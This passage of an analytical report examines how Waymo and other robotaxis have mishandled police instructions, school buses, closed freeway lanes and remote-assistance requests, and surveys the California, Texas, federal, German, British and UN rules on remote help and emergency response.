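The question may have made matters worse by asking two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. A "No" to either would have let the car proceed, so the answer did not show which one the assistant had got wrong. If the car had asked them separately and the assistant had denied that the vehicle was a school bus, the software could have asked again, because the sensors could probably identify a school bus well.

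The assistant may also have taken the passing traffic as a sign that the lights were off, which would make this a small information cascade. Blurred video or a hasty reading of the question would explain the assistant's answer equally well. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause and is also investigating similar incidents, including one on 14 January involving a bus on a special-needs route.

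In November 2026, NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the 2025 update had failed. Most of the reported violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. If the cars in those violations stopped and then moved off to make room for the bus, the update did not work. If the violations instead resembled the January case, the update may have worked as intended, and Waymo needs to improve its remote assistance.

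### An officer hidden by traffic

On 8 May 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises the company's filing for recall 26E087, the car stopped, but crossing traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

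A crash report that Waymo sent to NHTSA probably describes the same collision, although the public version omits the day. According to the copy in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), officers were directing traffic at an Austin intersection at 10:01 one morning in May. The Waymo car stopped, waited for the cross traffic to clear and moved off. An officer had directed another car into the intersection, and the two collided while the Waymo car was travelling at 8 miles per hour (13 kilometres per hour). Both cars needed towing, but nobody reported an injury.

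If these were the same crash, the May report omits the most important facts. It describes what appears to be an ordinary collision at a junction, and does not mention that an officer had told the Waymo car to stop or that the car had lost sight of the officer. Only the recall, filed six months later, shows that the car obeyed the officer's instruction at first and then stopped obeying it.

An officer's instruction to stop normally lasts until the officer cancels it, even if the driver can no longer see the officer. Suppose that officers hold each line of traffic for 30 seconds on average, that the time remaining does not depend on how long the drivers have already waited, and that a van blocks the view for 3 seconds. The chance that the officer releases the car in that time is only about 10%. The crossing traffic was also evidence that the officer was still holding the Waymo car back. Software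 that checks only for a visible "stop" signal uses none of this information once something blocks its view.

If the car kept following an officer's instruction to stop until it saw a new one, it would stay where it was when a lorry hid the officer's wave to proceed, or when the officer left after the traffic lights came back on. The software therefore also needs to recognise signs that the instruction has probably ended, such as other cars in the same line moving off. If the signs are unclear, it can ask a remote assistant, who may be able to see the officer in the recorded video.

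The driver of the other car was following an officer's direction and had good reason to expect the crossing traffic to wait. When an officer directs traffic at a junction, everyone relies on others to obey, so a vehicle that misses an instruction can endanger people who followed theirs. Waymo began sending out a fix in mid-September and finished on 6 November.

### Closed freeway lanes and a moving roadblock

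Waymo opened freeway trips to the public in late 2025, and its cars have repeatedly driven into lanes that road crews had closed. The dates in the table come mainly from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) and Rivers's (2026) summary of the latest filing, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

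| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Waymo updates the software on its driverless cars |
| Late July | Freeway rides resume |
| 1 October – 6 November | Eight more closed-lane incidents |
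| 6 November | A car tries to pass a police traffic break |
| 9 November | Three more closed-lane incidents |
| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymo cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

The first recall, which covered 3,871 cars, gives two reasons for the incidents. Some cars failed to recognise the construction zone, and a car that has not recognised a closure will not ask for help. Some cars also gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. This second reason is a failure to obey an override, because cones and closure signs carry the road authority's instruction to stay out even when nobody is there to give it. If software treats a row of cones as one hazard to weigh against others, it may enter the closed lane whenever the open one looks worse.

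A passenger's account suggests how that could happen. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade described a trip in May when lanes were merging and "cars were all over the place". He said the car then sped through the construction zone with police chasing it, and eventually exited into a residential neighbourhood. This is one frightened passenger's memory of a confusing event, and the recall filing does not specify which hazards the cars were avoiding.

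In June, Waymo changed its software to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority and slow down when the car might be in one. It also made more remote assistance available to cars already in a zone. That help comes late, because an assistant might need ten seconds to understand the scene, and a car travelling at 100 kilometres per hour covers 278 metres in that time.

The eleven incidents between 1 October and 9 November showed that the changes had not solved the problem. It is harder to tell whether they had reduced it. The April and May recall described thirteen incidents, but nobody has published the number of freeway miles over which either set occurred.

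The traffic break on 6 November involved a different kind of override. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that one or more patrol cars zigzag slowly across all the lanes with their lights on, to hold traffic behind them and open a gap ahead. Hogan had never heard of the manoeuvre before moving to California, but slowed down on first meeting one because a police car was swerving in front, so human drivers can obey this instruction without having learned it.

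The Waymo car had the same evidence but tried to get past until officers blocked it with their vehicles. According to Rivers, it briefly drove on the shoulder before they stopped it. Anyone clearing the debris ahead was relying on no vehicle getting through. Blocking the car worked because it could avoid a collision without understanding what the police were doing.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, and the order became public six days later. A DMV spokesman said in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) that driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering active construction zones with workers and equipment in them. The order covers commercial service and driverless testing and has no end date. Waymo must first show that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones,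 emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain.

The DMV cited the traffic break and an incident in which three cars entered a closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) dates the second to 5 November, but Rivers's summary of the recall filing lists three incidents on 9 November, which could involve the same cars. Waymo said the encounters on Route 101 caused no injuries or collisions. It also took its cars off freeways in its other markets but continued to provide more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets.

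Recall 26E086 covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a software remedy and keeping the cars off freeways. This restriction works whether or not a car can recognise a closed lane, but it suspends freeway service. The DMV's condition will be hard to meet in full, because a company can test its cars on roadworks and traffic breaks but cannot list every other situation that might occur on a freeway.

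### When the right action is not available

In August 2025, a grass fire broke out beside Interstate 280 near Redwood City, California. Highway patrol officers directed traffic back against the normal direction of the freeway, which a Waymo car could not do. A remote assistant called 911, and an officer then spent about 30 minutes manually moving the car to a park-and-ride lot. These details come from Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written summary of reporting by the technology news site TechCrunch, so they are less certain than those in the official filings.

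The officers' instruction was valid, and a human was available to interpret it, but the car had no means of carrying it out. A remote assistant can suggest only actions that the software is able and permitted to perform, and these evidently did not include driving the wrong way along a freeway. More assistants or faster answers would not have helped.

There is good reason for such a limit, because a car that can drive against freeway traffic whenever a remote assistant approves could kill people if the assistant makes a mistake. Designers could require approval from two people, or a signed message from the highway patrol, and limit the car to walking pace. Otherwise an officer has to move the car, as happened here. That takes an officer away from the fire for half an hour, and the problem gets worse as the number of driverless cars grows. Machine Herald also reports that an officer drove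 a stalled robotaxi out of an intersection in Nashville in March 2026.

A vehicle's default action can also be the wrong one, as in an older case from October 2023. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car braked hard but hit her and stopped. Its software misidentified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, as it was designed to do after a minor crash, and dragged her about 6 metres (20 feet). She survived with serious injuries, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

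Moving out of traffic is usually safer than stopping in a lane, and Smith's proposed minimum standard would normally require it, but in this case the car should have stayed where it was. A default is useful because the vehicle can follow it without understanding the situation, but it rests on an assumption, which here was that nobody was underneath the car. After a collision, a vehicle could stay still until a sensor or a human has confirmed that nobody is underneath. It would sometimes block a lane after a minor bump, but that is much less serious than moving with someone under the car.

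### What the failures have in common

Most of these events began with an everyday situation, such as a failed traffic light, a bus stopping for children or an officer directing traffic. Waymo's patent application listed broken traffic lights and people directing traffic among the reasons to ask for help. The cars then mishandled a complication, such as hundreds of cars asking for help at once or a vehicle passing in front of the officer. A list that includes "person directing traffic" may not cover what to do when that person disappears from view.

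The cars also tended to stop when they should have, then make the wrong decision about whether or how to move again. This happened in the blackout, at the school bus, in front of the officer and after the Cruise collision. The main exception was the closed freeway lanes, which the cars entered at speed. Stopping gives a car more time to decide what to do, but not necessarily better information.

Remote assistants were overloaded in San Francisco, gave a wrong answer in Austin and could not get the car moving at the fire in Redwood City. Hiring more assistants would address only the overload. Training and clearer questions might have prevented the wrong answer, while the car at the fire needed either permission to make more kinds of manoeuvre or someone at the scene.

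The repairs have also been narrow. Waymo updated its software for school buses and construction zones, and violations of both kinds continued afterwards. The updates may have prevented other incidents, but fixing one cause of an error leaves the other causes in place, and the next failure may look identical from outside.

### What publicised cases leave out

How much attention a failure gets has little to do with how common it is. A video of the traffic break drew more than 3.3 million views, but people have little reason to film a car that correctly stays behind a patrol car. Investigators could reconstruct what happened in Austin because the bus had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms. There may be no public record when a car passes the stop arm of a bus without cameras, or when a remote assistant gives a wrong answer that does no harm.

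A list of failures therefore cannot provide a rate. Waymo's eleven closed-lane incidents in 40 days amount to about one for every 260,000 trips if the company carried out half a million trips a week in that period. But most of those trips may not have used a freeway, so the rate per freeway trip was higher, and nobody outside the company can calculate it. More failures can also reach the news while each car is getting safer. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, while the newspaper's analysis of federal data found that the company's crash rate per million miles was falling.

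The cases also do not show how well human drivers would have handled the same situations. Five human drivers passed the school bus in Austin, four of them before the Waymo car did, but a single stop is little evidence of how often people pass school buses in general. At the traffic break, by contrast, the human drivers stayed behind the patrol cars without difficulty.

The cases are also a poor guide to which strategy is best. They include several failures of asking and obeying, but no failed radio negotiation and no misleading broadcast of a planned path. Robotaxis often ask for help and meet police officers, but few vehicles on public roads negotiate by radio, so radio negotiation would rarely appear in accident reports even if it worked badly.

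## What fleet records show and what regulators require

Robotaxi companies' own records could show how often driverless cars need help or get stuck, which news reports cannot. A company can log every request for help, every answer and every unplanned stop. The companies have published little of this data, and regulators have only begun to ask for it.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that, as of 17 February 2026, about 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The fleet drove more than four million miles and provided more than 400,000 rides a week. The median one-way latency between a vehicle and an agent was about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

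With one agent for every 43 vehicles, the agents cannot be driving the cars or watching each one continuously. But the ratio doesn't show how often the cars need help. Seventy agents working round the clock provide about 706,000 minutes of work a week. If each request takes one minute, the number of requests depends on how much of that time the agents spend answering them:

| Share of agents' time spent answering | Requests a week | Miles between requests |
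|---|---|---|
| 100% | 706,000 | 6 |
| 50% | 353,000 | 11 |
| 10% | 71,000 | 57 |
| 1% | 7,100 | 570 |

All four rows fit the published ratio. The true distance between requests is probably well above 6 miles, because requests would pile up if the agents were always busy. Some of the 70 agents also belong to an Event Response Team, which deals with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. Longer requests would increase the distances in the last column. Operators in the earlier field trials needed 162 seconds per request when a vehicle could not explain its problem. At that rate, even agents who never paused could handle only one request every 15 miles.

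The fleet has grown since February. Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) cites a report by the news site Semafor that the company wants 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. At February's ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. Waymo might manage with fewer on an ordinary day, but not when one event stops many cars at once.

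Passengers could answer some of the simpler questions, but often nobody is on board. Waymo's cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger, according to state data described in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

### What seven companies told a senator

On 3 February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions about remote assistance to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office published the resulting study, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), at the end of March. It relies on the companies' answers and follow-up correspondence, so it contains no independent measurements.

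All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles receive help. Waymo was the only one with agents abroad. They made up half of its remote assistance workforce, and they needed a local driving licence but not an American one. The companies' latency figures varied, and some gave none:

| Company | One-way latency in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 on average, 500 at worst |
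| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from vehicle to agent, 80 in the other direction |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not disclosed |

Markey's office considers this range a serious risk and cites the finding that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. It also acknowledges that no research has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance, which most of these companies provide and where short delays matter much less.

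Unlike the other companies, Tesla also lets its staff drive a vehicle remotely, at up to 10 miles per hour (16 kilometres per hour). At that speed a car travels 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, enough to reach a pedestrian standing close by. Tesla's latency is therefore the most important figure missing from the table. The company allows remote driving only after its staff have exhausted the other ways of intervening, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News* that one of Tesla's recent filings to NHTSA concerns a crash classified as a remote operator collision.

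Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk", while Waymo wrote only that its software can reject suggestions. The Austin school bus case, which the study cites, shows that a Waymo car will not always reject bad advice, but this doesn't contradict Waymo's more careful statement. Markey's office also asks whether the assistant in that case lacked a US licence or was looking at outdated images. The assistant probably had a US licence, because they worked in Michigan and only Waymo's overseas agents may hold foreign licences, but they may have been looking at outdated images.

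### Whether agents only advise

Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee in February that the agents "provide guidance, they do not remotely drive the vehicles", according to SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026). Waymo argues that agents respond only when a vehicle requests help, that the vehicle may reject the answer, and that the vehicle's software does all the driving. The staffing ratio is consistent with this, and such help counts as remote assistance under J3016.

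Markey objected at the hearing that overseas agents might be working from old information and that the connection could be open to attack. But the senator's letter to NHTSA also calls remote assistance an important redundancy mechanism, so the dispute is over how much the vehicles depend on it and how well it works. An agent who never touches a steering wheel can still cause a car to pass a school bus. Five kinds of figures would go a long way towards settling the matter:

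- how many requests vehicles make per thousand miles, by type of situation
- how long they wait for an answer, on the worst days as well as on average
- how often the answers are wrong, according to people who later review the recordings
- how often vehicles reject wrong answers, and how often they reject right ones
- where vehicles stop, and for how long, when no answer comes.

Suppose that agents answer 10,000 requests and get 300 of them (3%) wrong. If the vehicles reject 290 of the wrong answers, the companies' assurances are largely justified. If they reject only 30, they act on 270 mistakes, and it is misleading to call the agents' answers "advice".

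Markey has focused on how often cars get help, but that figure could mislead if companies published it alone. A car that asks before crossing every dark junction appears less autonomous than one that crosses without asking, although it may be safer. A company under pressure to report fewer requests could do so by making its cars ask less when they are unsure. Publishing errors alongside requests would make this easier to detect.

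In January, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) announced his AV Safety Data Act, which would make companies report their miles and unplanned stoppages. These figures would give a rate of stoppages but not the number of requests that agents resolved before anyone noticed a problem.

### Police and firefighters as roadside assistance

When remote help fails, the work often falls to emergency services. At a San Francisco hearing on the December blackout, Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's emergency management department, testified that police and other responders were having to move Waymo cars themselves. Futurism quoted her as saying that they were becoming "a default roadside assistance for these vehicles", which the city did not consider tenable. Police had helped clear cars from at least four intersections during the blackout. One member of Carroll's staff who called the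 company spent 53 minutes on hold, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026).

Waymo replied that first responders had asked for the ability to disengage the software and move a car. It said it did not want this to become the default and preferred its cars to leave the traffic lane by themselves. A company representative also told the hearing that Waymo had helped train 1,000 of the city's first responders. Bilal Mahmood, a city supervisor, objected that this only prepared responders to keep doing the company's work. An officer who finds a car blocking a fire engine should be able to move it at once, but training officers to do so doesn't reduce the number of cars they have to move.

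The problem recurred on 4 July 2026, when Waymo cars ran out of power in heavy San Francisco traffic and needed towing. Four days later, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with first responders. Vehicles had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and cones. The agency said emergency scenes were not rare edge cases. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that emergency crews do not bring extra people to drive robotaxis away.

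### Stoppages and crashes

Waymo's crash record is much better than these events might suggest. Waymo's own researchers found that its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death over their first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, than estimated for human drivers in the same cities. That comparison predates Waymo's public freeway service, but a more recent Los Angeles Times analysis of federal data found a falling crash rate.

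A crash rate leaves out most of the harm that a stopped car can do. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance for ten minutes and the patient dies, the crash rate doesn't change. A company that makes its cars stop whenever they are unsure may even lower its crash rate while increasing the harm from stopped cars.

Average stoppage rates can also mislead. The union that sponsored California's new robotaxi law counted more than 1,500 stoppages during the blackout, which is compatible with a fleet of about 1,000 cars in the city because one car can stop several times. These stoppages happened in one city on one day, when emergency crews also needed the streets. Averaged over a year of driving at February's mileage, 1,500 stoppages would amount to only one every 139,000 miles. Regulators therefore need to know how many cars stopped at the same time and in the same place, as well as how many stopped per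 mile. Nobody systematically counts how often human drivers block fire engines, so there is no human rate for comparison.

### California's orders to fleets

California has the most detailed rules on these matters in the United States. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024), whose main provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, requires a company that runs vehicles without a human operator on board to have a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials. A remote human operator must answer within 30 seconds. Robotaxis also need a two-way voice link, so that an officer standing beside one can reach an operator just as quickly. The operator must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it or make it move as the official directs.

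Officials can also send an *emergency geofencing message*, which identifies an area and how long vehicles should stay out of it. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. This remote override resembles the prescriptive class of cooperation in SAE International's scheme, and it works even if the cars cannot recognise a fire or a police cordon. It would have done little for the traffic break in November, which ended before anyone could have specified an area to avoid.

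The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and the statute sets no deadline for clearing the area. A car averaging 30 kilometres per hour can travel a kilometre in two minutes, so some cars may enter before the order reaches them. Others may be unable to leave because they are stuck in traffic or waiting for help. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) states that violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension.

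The 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from vehicles, so a company could answer every police call on time while its cars waited 20 minutes at dark junctions for a remote assistant.

### The law that takes effect in 2028

A second California law, SB 1246, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026, addresses some of these gaps from July 2028. The Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) describes its main duties. When a vehicle blocks traffic or an official asks, the company must immediately send a *local incident technician*, who can move or tow the vehicle. During a fleetwide failure, companies must tell local authorities the location and condition of their vehicles. A company may have to pay up to $10,000 for each vehicle that blocks emergency operations for more than 30 minutes.

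The legislature weakened the bill considerably before passing it:

| Subject | Bill in March 2026 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Remote staff | One for every three robotaxis | No ratio |
| Technicians | At the scene within 10 minutes | Sent immediately; DMV to set reasonable arrival times |
| Penalty for obstructing an emergency | $10,000, however brief the obstruction | Up to $10,000 after 30 minutes |
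| Staff who must be in the US | Assistants, drivers and technicians | Remote drivers |

The industry had good reason to object to the 10-minute rule. Companies pointed out that some stretches of California highway run more than 60 miles between exits. A later draft allowed technicians 20 minutes, a limit they had to meet 90% of the time, and allowed one remote worker for every five vehicles, according to the California Legislature's *SB 1246 (Cortese)*. But 30 minutes, the threshold for penalties, is a very long time for an ambulance to be blocked.

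The rule in the last row of the table makes the distinction between advice and driving a legal one. Waymo's agents in the Philippines may keep helping cars in California because they only assist, but anyone who steers a car remotely must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in the state. A company therefore has a reason to classify borderline work, such as telling a car when to start across a one-lane bridge, as assistance.

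Instead of a staffing ratio, the law requires communications capacity for "the maximum number of concurrent remote assistance or teleoperations sessions", according to the digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026). This adds little if the maximum is the number of sessions a company's existing staff can handle, but is demanding if it is the number a citywide emergency could produce. Even then, a radio link for every car would be of limited use without enough people to respond.

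Suppose 1,000 cars in one city each ask a one-minute question at the same moment. Waymo's 70 agents, even if they ignored every other city, would need about 14 minutes to answer each car once. With one agent for every five cars (200 agents), this would take 5 minutes, and with one for every three (333 agents), it would take 3 minutes. But most of those agents would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Companies could instead train reserve staff, limit how many cars operate in one area, or enable cars to clear a junction without an answer, and the law leaves that choice to them.

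It also requires quarterly data on technicians' response times, obstructions, immobilised vehicles and fleetwide failures, and the DMV will publish summaries. The digest does not list routine remote assistance among the required data, so the figure that all seven companies withheld from Markey may stay secret.

### Texas and the federal government

After robotaxis blocked first responders, Texas adopted rules in 2026 requiring licensing, emergency response plans and stronger fleet oversight, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). A plan gives officers instructions before they meet a stalled car, but guarantees less than a fixed response time because a company can follow its plan and still leave a caller on hold.

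In its July letter, NHTSA called on companies to act but created no new federal duty, although it can already order recalls. The agency is also drafting its first major safety guidance for automated vehicles since 2017 and working on performance standards, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*. Morrison wants these standards to test specific "behavioral competencies" so that a manufacturer can know with certainty whether a vehicle passes.

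That approach suits situations that regulators can stage on a test track, such as an officer directing traffic or a lane closed with cones. It suits unforeseen situations less well, because companies can prepare for the test. Regulators could partly compensate by keeping the exact scenes secret or by testing the whole process of stopping, asking for help and moving off again.

Several bills in Congress would go further. A House transport bill would require all remote assistants and remote drivers for driverless commercial vehicles to work in the United States, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). A bill from Rep. Kevin Mullin would establish a national emergency hotline, geofence notices and minimum standards, according to his office's *Rep. Mullin Introduces Bill to Standardize Autonomous Vehicles Protocol During Emergencies* (2026). Congress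 is unlikely to act on Mullin's bill before the current session ends. The SELF DRIVE Act could override state rules such as California's.

### Germany, Britain and the United Nations

Germany's Road Traffic Act regulates how a driverless vehicle asks for help. Since 2021, it has required a *technical supervisor*, a person who can deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres. If the vehicle can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must enter a minimal risk condition, propose manoeuvres and send the supervisor enough data to judge them. For example, the supervisor might approve crossing a solid line to pass the stopped lorry. The vehicle must still refuse any manoeuvre that would endanger people.

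The Act puts into law much of what Waymo and Motional do by choice, including the final check by the vehicle, but it sets no ratio of supervisors to vehicles. It also requires a vehicle to enter a minimal risk condition if it loses its radio link. That is sensible for one car, but it could stop a whole fleet if a power cut disables the mobile network.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives licensed operators general responsibility for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody on board is in charge. The government plans to bring the Act fully into force in the second half of 2027 and to set the detailed duties in regulations. A separate permit scheme for automated taxis and buses requires officials to consult the emergency services likely to be affected, but this does not itself give police officers a way to direct a car.

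UN Regulation No. 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane. The car must ask the person in the driver's seat to take over, and if that person does not respond, the car must start a minimal risk manoeuvre. The regulation offers little guidance for an empty robotaxi. The UN forum that wrote it scheduled a June 2026 vote on a broader regulation for automated driving systems, which relies mainly on manufacturers' safety cases and on audits. National law still governs police powers.

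| Rules | Strategy they mandate | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| California, since July 2026 | Obeying officials' instructions and geofencing orders | How long a vehicle may wait for remote help |
| California, from July 2028 | Sending a technician to the scene | How many remote staff a disaster requires |
| Texas | Planning for emergencies | How well a plan has to work |
| US federal | None specific to remote help so far | Most of the details, until standards exist |
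| Germany | Stopping, proposing manoeuvres and asking a supervisor | How many vehicles one supervisor may serve |
| Britain | Detecting and responding to problems | Detailed duties, until regulations exist |
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Asking the driver, then stopping | Remote help for vehicles with no driver |

### Checking who gives an order

California's 2024 statute does not specify how a company should verify that an order comes from a real official. A geofencing message can arrive by any "commonly available" means, and the statute's definition of an emergency response official includes, but is not limited to, dispatchers, police and first responders. From 2028, it will also include parking enforcement staff. An agency that wants to send geofencing messages must first notify the company, which then has 30 business days to provide the necessary information. The agency and the company could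 use that time to agree on passwords or digital signatures, but the statute does not require them to.

Strict checks could block legitimate orders. During a wildfire, crews arrive from other counties, and a firefighter whose department has never registered may be the first to see that a road is unsafe. As with other overrides, companies could make the check stricter when a false order would do more harm. A company could immediately obey a message to keep out of a street and verify it afterwards. But before a car follows an order to drive against the traffic, an operator should confirm the order with a dispatcher or through the car's cameras.
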